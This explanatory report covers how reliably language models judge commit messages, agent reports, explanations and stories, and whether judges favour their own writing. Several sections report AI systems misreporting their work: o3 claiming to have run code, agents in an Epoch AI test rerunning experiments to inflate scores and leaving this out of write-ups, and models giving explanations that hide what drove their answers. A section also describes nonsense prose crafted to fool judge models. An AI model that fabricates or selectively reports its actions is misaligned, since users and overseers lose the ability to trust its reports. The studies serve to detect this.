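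- Six volunteers had scored 400 commit messages by human developers from 0 to 4, once for how well each message captured the change and once for how well it explained the reason.
- Three people had rated each of 1,163 short summaries of code, including for how adequately they covered the content.
- Nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

Earlier studies usually treated the median or average human rating as the right answer. They compared how well the model agreed with that rating to how well people agreed with one another. By this measure, GPT-4 seemed to beat people at judging how well commit messages explain a change. It scored 0.75 and people scored 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

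The comparison is unfair because combining six ratings smooths out quirks, which makes the combined rating easier to agree with than any one person's. He and colleagues therefore compared each person's ratings with the median of the other five. By this measure people scored 0.78, slightly better than GPT-4. The table gives the results of this fairer comparison, where the "original judge" is the best model from each earlier study (GPT-4 for commit messages, GPT-4-turbo for summaries and Mistral Large for readability).

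| What people rated | One person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message, what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Content of Java summaries | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The newer models were better than GPT-4 at judging what changed but worse at judging why. GPT-4 may have come close to people on the "why" question because a reader can often tell from the message alone whether it gives a reason, while judging what changed requires reading the code.

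People often disagreed too. All six volunteers gave the same "what" score to only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores differed by at least two points on 45%. Agreement about readability was lower still, so the models' low scores there are weaker evidence that the models judge it poorly. Two methods that combine several ratings from a smaller model scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, about as well as a person, but did much worse than people on the reasons for changes.

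He and colleagues also propose an overall score for judge models, which is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a typical person. Suppose three people all give a summary 5 out of 5, and a random scorer would be off by 2 points on average. A judge that gives it a 4 is off by 1 point and gets 0.5. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", so judge models are useful, though they fall short of a typical person.

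The volunteers rated how well a message explained the change, so a plausible invented reason could presumably score as high for "why" as the real one. Checking whether the reason is true requires someone who knows why the programmer made the change, or a record such as the original complaint.

### "I ran the tests and they pass"

An AI agent is a model that can use tools. It writes a command, the software around it runs the command, and the output becomes part of the text that the model continues. At the end, the agent usually reports what it did. *Concepts, narratives, and machines*, a blog post from March 2026, gives a made-up but typical report in which the agent describes how it traced a bug, added a fix, and "re-ran the project tests to confirm they're still clean". The post argues that language models are narrative engines, and that such a report is simply a reasonable way to continue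 a story about fixing software.

A model's report of its own work is a narrative whose content is factual, because each event it describes either happened or didn't. Users will rely on the report as they do on other statements of fact, whether or not a model can assert anything.

Unlike the reason for a change, the events are easy to check if the surrounding software keeps a log of every command, with its time and output. The model does not write this log, so an invented event in the report will not appear there. Suppose an agent reports, "I ran the tests and they pass." The log might show any of these things:

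- The agent never ran the tests.
- It ran them at 14:02 and changed the code again at 14:05.
- It ran 12 of the project's 80 tests.
- It deleted a failing test and then ran the rest.

The report is false in the first case. In the others it is arguably true but would mislead anyone who took it to mean the finished program passes all its tests. The log is good evidence only if the agent cannot edit it.

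In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often described actions it could not have taken. The model said it had run code, although it had no tools in these tests. In one conversation, it gave the user a large number and said it had used a program to check that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error. In another, it said it had run a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

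Transluce suggested that training with tools might lead a model to write as though it still had them. It also noted that the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so if a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model could only produce a plausible account, much as models make up plausible citations.

Agents that actually do the work can also describe it misleadingly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way to train language models. The target was the improvement achieved by a method in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

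Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which let random variation make their methods look better. For example, if a method had no effect but scores varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs would be about 3 points above the average. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

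The write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did little, while barely mentioning the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that probably knew the paper from training, searched the code for the name of the paper's method while working but did not mention the method in its account. This was one research task, so it does not show how often agents mislead people in everyday work.

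Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications. A reader can check a claim that the tests passed by finding one entry in the log, but to discover that an agent ran ten experiments and reported only the best, she has to read the whole log and notice what the report leaves out. Asking in advance for specific facts, such as the number of runs, the tests skipped and anything the agent couldn't do, probably helps, because a missing answer is easy to see.

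### Explanations of reasoning

A log of commands shows what an agent did, but not why. A user can ask the agent to explain, but models can be wrong about their own reasoning.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced which internal features affected the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

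That explanation describes a correct way to add, but it is false as an account of what the model did. The model presumably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, while training separately shaped how it calculates them.

The same research included a harder problem involving the cosine of a large number. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine internally, so it worked backwards from 4 to find a value for the cosine that would produce that answer, and presented the steps as a normal calculation. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the last would not have noticed.

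In these cases, the researchers could compare the explanation with the model's activations. This takes specialised tools and a lot of work, so a second Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used a simpler method. It gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The study then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

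Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. These models are old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. But the results show that even reasoning a model writes before it answers can omit what determined the answer.

The omissions matter less when a reader only needs to know whether the answer is right. If a model proves a theorem in Lean, the proof is just as good however the model found it. The omissions matter more when the explanation is a reason to trust the answer, as when a model explains why it rejected a job applicant or called a piece of code safe.

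Users can try a small version of the hint experiment. If a model gives price as its reason for rejecting a supplier, a user can lower the price, change nothing else, and ask again in several new conversations. If the model still rejects the supplier every time, price was probably not the deciding reason.

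## How well language models judge the quality of stories

Someone has to read a story to judge whether it is dull, because there is no check comparable to running tests on a program or comparing a report of work with a log. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge model instead, and some also train story-writing models on its scores.

### How a judge model works

A judge model is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains one or more texts and instructions for assessing them. It can score one text, choose the better of two or rank several, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. The prompt may also include a rubric of criteria or a reference, such as a correct answer.

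In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) first asked a language model to score a story on 11 qualities, such as surprise, all at once. The scores tended to rise and fall together, so they then asked about each quality in a separate conversation. In each conversation, they told the model to score the story from 1 to 5, justify the score in at most 30 words and quote a short excerpt as evidence.

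To test a judge, researchers compare its scores with those of human readers. Here is a made-up example:

| Story | Readers' average | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of story pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the readers. For example, four stories, A to D, make six pairs. If the judge orders four of the pairs correctly, reverses B and C, and gives A and C the same score, its accuracy is 67%. Random guessing would get about 50%.

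Rank correlations use the same kind of information. If S pairs are in the same order, R are reversed, J are tied only in the judge's scores and H are tied only in the readers' scores, then Kendall's τ is

> τ = (S − R) / √((S + R + J) × (S + R + H))

In the example, τ is (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5), or about 0.55. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 corresponds to an accuracy of 65%.

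Readers also disagree with one another, so researchers measure that too, often with a statistic called kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each call half the stories creative, they will agree on about 50% by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

### Two hundred short stories

Tutone and colleagues took 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to one another's prompts. They then had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) write 20 stories each, using 100 other prompts from the forum. 115 people and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories without any information about who or what had written them. The table gives the average scores.

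| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
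| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers rated the two sets of stories similarly. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), where they rated the models' stories higher. The judge scored the models' stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

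The novelty scores are better evidence of the judge's bias than the creativity scores. For novelty, the judge rated the models' stories 0.70 higher than the human stories, while readers rated them only 0.15 higher. For creativity, the judge gave every model-written story 5, but its average for the human stories was 4.90, so about nine in ten of those scores must also have been 5. That gap of 0.10 is no larger than the readers' own gap of 0.11.

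The wording of the scale may explain why the judge gave such high scores. The readers' scale ran from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge's prompt defined 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality being rated. A story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. But the wording doesn't explain why the human stories lost more marks.

Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge could tell the better human stories from the worse ones. The correlation (τ) between its scores and the readers' was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was not statistically distinguishable from zero for effectiveness, novelty, surprise or usefulness. They could not run the same check on the creativity of the models' stories because the judge gave every story a 5, which left no ranking to compare with the readers'.

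The judge also seems to have applied a different idea of creativity than readers did. Readers tended to give high marks for novelty, originality and surprise to the stories they called creative. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise. It even tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose words were easier for it to predict.

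These correlations would look low even for a good judge, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. Suppose that two readers' scores for the same stories correlate at 0.3. A judge that perfectly predicted the average score of a very large group of readers would correlate with the average of 2.2 readers at only √(2.2 × 0.3 / (1 + 1.2 × 0.3)), or about 0.7. Kendall's τ is usually lower, so its limit would be about 0.5. Compared with that limit, 0.31 is respectable, but 0.01 is very poor unless the readers agreed very little about what was surprising.

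Translation may have hidden some differences between the two sets of stories. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, so anyone who read those in Italian read a model's wording.

One judge's failure shows that this method sometimes fails badly, but not that every judge would fail. Llama 3.3 is older and weaker than the models whose stories it scored. Tutone and colleagues chose it because other researchers can run it themselves, and they note that leading commercial models often agree with people slightly better. Llama wrote none of the stories, so its bias is not strictly self-preference, which the next section covers. The human-written stories came from hobbyists on a Reddit forum, so the readers' verdict suggests that models write very short fiction about as well as those hobbyists.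 It doesn't show how models compare with published authors.

### Nonsense that sounds literary

Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich looked for sentences that would fool language models acting as judges (*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, The Star, March 2026). He started with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote it many times, adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

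The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions scored well despite ending with "Photons whispering prayers". The nonsense did not deserve its high scores, though a low score for the plain text would be fair because it is not great literature. When Heilig added similar phrases to an argument, the models' ratings of it also changed, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

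Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, a later test with the same phrases would understate the weakness.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at Cambridge who was not involved, replied that people may not be very different from models, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. Testing this would require giving the same sentences to human readers. But even if individual readers are as easy to fool, five editors at a magazine would have different blind spots, whereas a writer who finds a phrase that fools one copy of a model can use it on every copy. Shevlin also warns that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use models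 to review submissions.

### Easy comparisons and hard ones

Language models judge large groups of stories better than individual ones. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), describes a 2024 study by Chhun and colleagues in which models rated 1,056 stories on six criteria. Ranking whole story-writing systems by the models' scores gave results close to people's rankings, but agreement on individual stories was only weak to moderate.

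Averaging can explain the difference. If a judge's score for a single story is typically off by 1 point in a random direction, its average over 100 stories will be off by only about 0.1. But averaging does not remove an error that is always in the same direction. A judge that adds half a point to every smooth, detailed story will add half a point to the average of any system that writes such stories. A judge may therefore be good at comparing two versions of one model but bad at comparing a model with people.

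Language models can also recognise large differences in quality. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked DeepSeek R1 to sort 30 texts into six levels, from the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. The model placed 24 correctly. However, the levels differ in genre as well as quality, and a model can tell a news report from a forum post without judging literary merit. The model also recognised the author or the work in six cases.

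Moëll's second experiment is more informative. He took five famous passages, weakened particular features of each and had the model score the results out of 10. On average, simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by about 0.4 points, making the voice generic by 2.3, simplifying the structure by 2.8, and making all the changes at once by 5.6. So the model's scores do fall when good prose gets much worse, although part of the drop may be because the altered passages were harder to recognise as classics. The result is compatible with Heilig's, since a judge that rewards elaborate structure and an unusual voice for their own sake would score the simplified Woolf lower and would also give the whispering photons a higher score.

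The hardest task is choosing between two competent pieces. Chen and colleagues' test set, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, each marked with the text people preferred. They showed each pair to the model judges twice, swapping the order the second time. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed with the order | Accuracy when the verdict stayed the same |
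|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

When a judge sees a pair twice with the order swapped and picks the same position both times, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 163 of the 263 pairs. On the other 100, it chose the text that people preferred 72 times. Users can therefore ask a judge twice, with the order swapped, and discard verdicts that change, much as Kalai and colleagues had models decline to answer when two attempts disagreed. This does not help with every model. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict, but it was still wrong on 43% of the pairs where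 it was consistent.

Giving the judges a rubric barely changed their average accuracy on creative writing, which was 57.7% without one and 57.8% with one. When they judged whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, a reference answer raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%, but stories have no reference answer.

Newer and more capable models were not clearly better judges. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B, although differences of a few points mean little with only 263 pairs. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and may do better, but their skill at other tasks is weak evidence that they will.

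On the FlawedFictions benchmark, cited in the survey by Liu and colleagues, models' ability to detect plot holes fell sharply as stories got longer. Models might have been expected to do better here, since internal coherence is the most checkable part of a story's quality.

### Finding good phrases and bad ones

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on individual phrases. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by models. They marked whether each highlighted phrase made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

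The researchers then asked five leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find the phrases that the writers had marked as novel, and separately those that did not fit. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's choices that match the writers' choices) with recall (the share of the writers' choices that the model finds):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

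For example, if the writers mark 10 phrases and the model picks 20, of which 6 match, precision is 0.3, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.4, or 40 on a scale of 0 to 100.

GPT-5 scored about 41 at identifying novel phrases, compared with 10 for random choices. It scored about 14 at identifying phrases that did not fit, compared with 2 for random choices, and no model reached 20 on this task. The models were much better than chance at both tasks but missed most of the faults.

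One phrase that did not fit came from GPT-5 itself, which wrote that a character said his blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Heilig's nonsense would fool a judge that can spot an unusual phrase but often can't tell when one doesn't work.

A score of 41 is better than it looks, because the writers rarely chose the same phrases. They marked about 7% of the highlighted phrases as novel. These roughly 600 marks covered 589 different phrases, so most of those phrases must have been marked only once. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, but they used a version that assumes a 50% chance of agreement. By that measure, two people who each marked 7% of phrases at random would get about 0.74.

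In a separate dataset, three expert writers had compared writing graduates' imitations of famous authors with imitations by models. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel phrases for its length, but the number of faults GPT-5 found did not predict their preferences.

Models that match hobbyists on a forum, as in the finding of Tutone and colleagues, can still fall well short of professionals. In a small follow-up to the study, the odds that the writers would call a phrase creative were about half as high for phrases by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for phrases by the *New Yorker* authors.

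### Whether models write kitsch

Critics often find model-written stories hollow, yet some readers prefer them to human ones. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that both reactions are right. They use "kitsch" for work that looks like art but aims for mass appeal, such as garden gnomes or very sentimental music. Drawing on Tomas Kulka's book about kitsch, they say it appeals to stock emotions such as love and nostalgia, depicts its subject in a conventional, instantly recognisable way, and adds little to what people already associate with it.

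Their argument is roughly this:

1. A model learns to predict likely words, so its style tends to be conventional and its emotions common ones.
2. Post-training on human preferences rewards whatever most raters like.
3. A model has no inner life, so it has nothing of its own to communicate.
4. Therefore, when a model tries to make art, it generally produces kitsch.

The study used ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition to test whether readers notice this. GPT-4o reduced each story to a short premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. One winner is about a drunk man who sits on a park bench for hours with no one left to go home to. In GPT-4o's version, a grieving father decides that "maybe, just maybe, he could honor her memory by trying to change himself".

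A group of 101 readers, who did not know where the stories came from, chose one of four definitions of kitsch. They then said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more.

| Definition of kitsch | Readers | Votes for GPT-4o's story as kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 71% |
| Bad art | 22 | 32% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42% |

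Overall, readers found GPT-4o's story more enjoyable in 67% of votes. Readers who defined kitsch as easy reading found it more enjoyable 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier of the two stories, and 52% of the time when they didn't. These readers seem to have enjoyed stories partly for being kitschy.

The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4o's stories are sentimental, easy and popular, though it covers only ten pairs and one older model. It does not test the third premise, since readers can't see whether a text had an intention behind it. The first premise also needs qualifying, because how likely a word is depends on the text before it. If a prompt reads like the opening of an experimental novel, experimental sentences become likely.

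The second premise depends on whose preferences developers use. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine training that would avoid kitsch, but expert taste is at least partly learnable, and developers could reward it. Saakyan and colleagues tested a scoring model trained on model-written passages and experts' improved versions of them. It gave higher scores to passages whose phrases writers in their own study had judged creative and fitting.

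Klinge and colleagues tested human readers, so their results can't show directly why judge models give fluent stories high marks. Judge models learn from texts and preferences similar to those readers' own, so their scores may well reflect similar tastes. This would explain why Llama gave higher originality scores to more predictable stories. But Heilig's nonsense is neither conventional nor easy to read, though like kitsch it looks like art. Judge models probably give high scores for surface signs of literary quality in general, such as smoothness or ornament. Researchers could test this by having judge models and people score plain, smooth and ornate versions of the same story.

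### What a reliable judge would agree with

In a 2024 study described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 applied the same tests, and their answers had almost no correlation with the writers'. Those models are long out of date, but the study also showed how much experts disagree. The writers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.41 overall and from 0.27 to 0.66 on individual tests.

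Disagreement among readers limits how well any judge can do, but it does not explain a correlation near zero, because the writers agreed with one another well above chance. On another set of criteria, the Psychological Depth Scale, human readers agreed strongly (0.72), so there was clearly a shared human view for the models to match. The models' correlation with those readers averaged 0.51 and was highest for empathy, at 0.68. Agreement among readers and correlation with them are different statistics, so the 0.72 and 0.51 can be compared only roughly.

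Readers sometimes disagree because they define a word differently. Before their main experiment, Klinge and colleagues ran a pilot in which readers used their own definitions of kitsch. The overall vote on which story was kitschier split 51% to 49%. But readers who associated kitsch with emotion gave 68% of their votes to GPT-4o's story, while those who took it to mean bad art gave that story 31%. A judge that predicted either group's votes fairly well could still have scored near chance against the overall vote.

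Other disagreement is about taste. Saakyan and colleagues found that the faults GPT-5 identified helped predict which of two texts ordinary chatbot users would prefer, but not which one experts would. A claim that a judge agrees with people is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which people. A judge like this could be more useful to a publisher of popular fiction than to the editor of a literary magazine.

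A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the texts is unreliable for any purpose, but a consistent one may still make the same mistake every time. The judges in the study by Chhun and colleagues gave similar ratings under four versions of the prompt but could not justify them well. Llama was also perfectly consistent when it gave all 100 model-written stories a 5 for creativity.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that people's and models' judgments of literary style depend partly on who they think wrote the text, so even a single reader's opinion may change. A model that matched a group of readers perfectly in a blind test could therefore disagree with them once they saw the author's name.

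## Whether a model favours its own writing

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own text more than its quality warrants. It matters most when one model both writes and judges, for example when a company uses its own model to compare a new version with rival models.

### Early evidence

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by a person or another model and chose the better one. In a separate test, it had to identify which one it had written.

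All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 also recognised its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised theirs more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation cannot prove this.

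The models' judgements were not very consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

### Better answers and guesses

A model that prefers its own text may simply be right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem like this:

> P(judge picks its own text) = σ(δ + b)

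Here δ is how much better the judge's text really is, b is the judge's bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The judge picks its own text 73% of the time if δ is 1 and b is 0, when it has no bias, but also if δ is 0 and b is 1, when all of its preference is bias. The 73% alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Chen and colleagues therefore took how often a model preferred its own answers and subtracted how often an outside panel of three models preferred them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, although its 52.3% alone would suggest a slight bias. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

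By this measure, small models seemed the most biased. The gap between the judge and the panel was 41.7 percentage points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the smallest, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. But a judge that guesses would produce the same pattern. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, and it judges at random. It will pick its own answer 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 points, even though it would pick another model's equally bad answer just as often.

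### A control for guessing

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate bias from guessing. They took only the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than the answer it was competing with, so that quality could not justify a vote for it. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally wrong answer and asked the judge again. For each question x, they calculated

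> Δs(x) = s(x, own wrong answer, better answer) − s(x, other model's wrong answer, better answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. The average of Δs over all the questions is the self-preference that remains. Here is a made-up example with three questions:

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for other model's wrong answer | Difference |
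|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

This judge wrongly votes for itself half the time, but it votes for another model's wrong answers nearly as often. Ordinary bad judgement therefore accounts for 90% of the apparent self-preference, which a researcher would miss without the control.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons, using the methods of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and Chen. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In 44% of the experiments, the judges showed no bias or a bias against their own writing.

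The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over vote for another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Following instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

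The smallest Qwen model was only guessing, though it had looked very biased. The 32-billion-parameter version chose its own worse answers much less often, but more than half of those choices remained after the control. Larger models therefore seem to make fewer mistakes as judges, but a larger share of those mistakes seems to reflect real self-preference. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, which counts against the original finding about summaries.

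The control has weaknesses too. Two wrong answers can differ in quality, because one may contain a small slip while the other is nonsense. Where a task had no correct answer, other models judged which response was worse. If a judge favours the style of every model that resembles it, subtracting its vote for a similar model would hide part of that bias. The tasks were mostly maths, code, multiple-choice questions, translation and summaries, so the 89.6% may not apply to stories.

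### Self-preference in story choices

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task closer to fiction writing. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence ideas about events, characters, settings and style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated the task 30 times. Because all the sentences came from the same list, a judge could not recognise a model by its prose. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

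All ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7, with the chooser's identity hidden. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Grok 4.3 gave its own sets 0.67 points less. After adjusting for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18 points, although a more cautious analysis of all ten found no significant effect.

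This suggests that models don't particularly favour their own story ideas. They could still favour their own prose, which the experiment excluded. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that style matters. When they had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the apparent bias of a version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured self-preference in prose, though the texts were feedback on stories, not stories. Compared with other judges, Gemma preferred its own family's feedback 3.8 points more often, Llama 2.6 points more often and Qwen 2.8 points less often. Any self-preference was therefore small and not consistent across model families.

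### Whether training gives the judge the writer's taste

A judge could also favour its own writing without recognising it. If post-training makes a model's stories more predictable and also teaches the model to prefer predictable stories, the model will give high marks to work like its own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two small families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training.

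They measured predictability by giving a model a story one token at a time and averaging its surprise:

> surprise = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the story, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The model's input included the writing prompt before the story. Without it, short texts looked unpredictable only because the first few words of any text are hard to guess.

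Post-training did make the writing more predictable. It made Zephyr's stories 24% to 25% less surprising and OLMo-2's 7% to 9% less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family that had not been post-trained.

Training hardly changed the models' preferences. Each version of each model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. When asked which story was better, no trained model showed an estimated increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable story. The data cannot rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

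Training had a much clearer effect on how the judges applied the word "creative". As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before post-training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, trained on example answers | 47% | 97% |
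| OLMo-2, then trained on preferences | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, before post-training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, trained on example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, then trained on preferences (final version) | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed the check when the question said "more creative" and passed it when the question said "better". Most of the failing judges tended to choose whichever text came first, but Zephyr's first trained version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. That would also help explain why Heilig's literary nonsense got high marks, though he tested much larger models and asked about literary quality.

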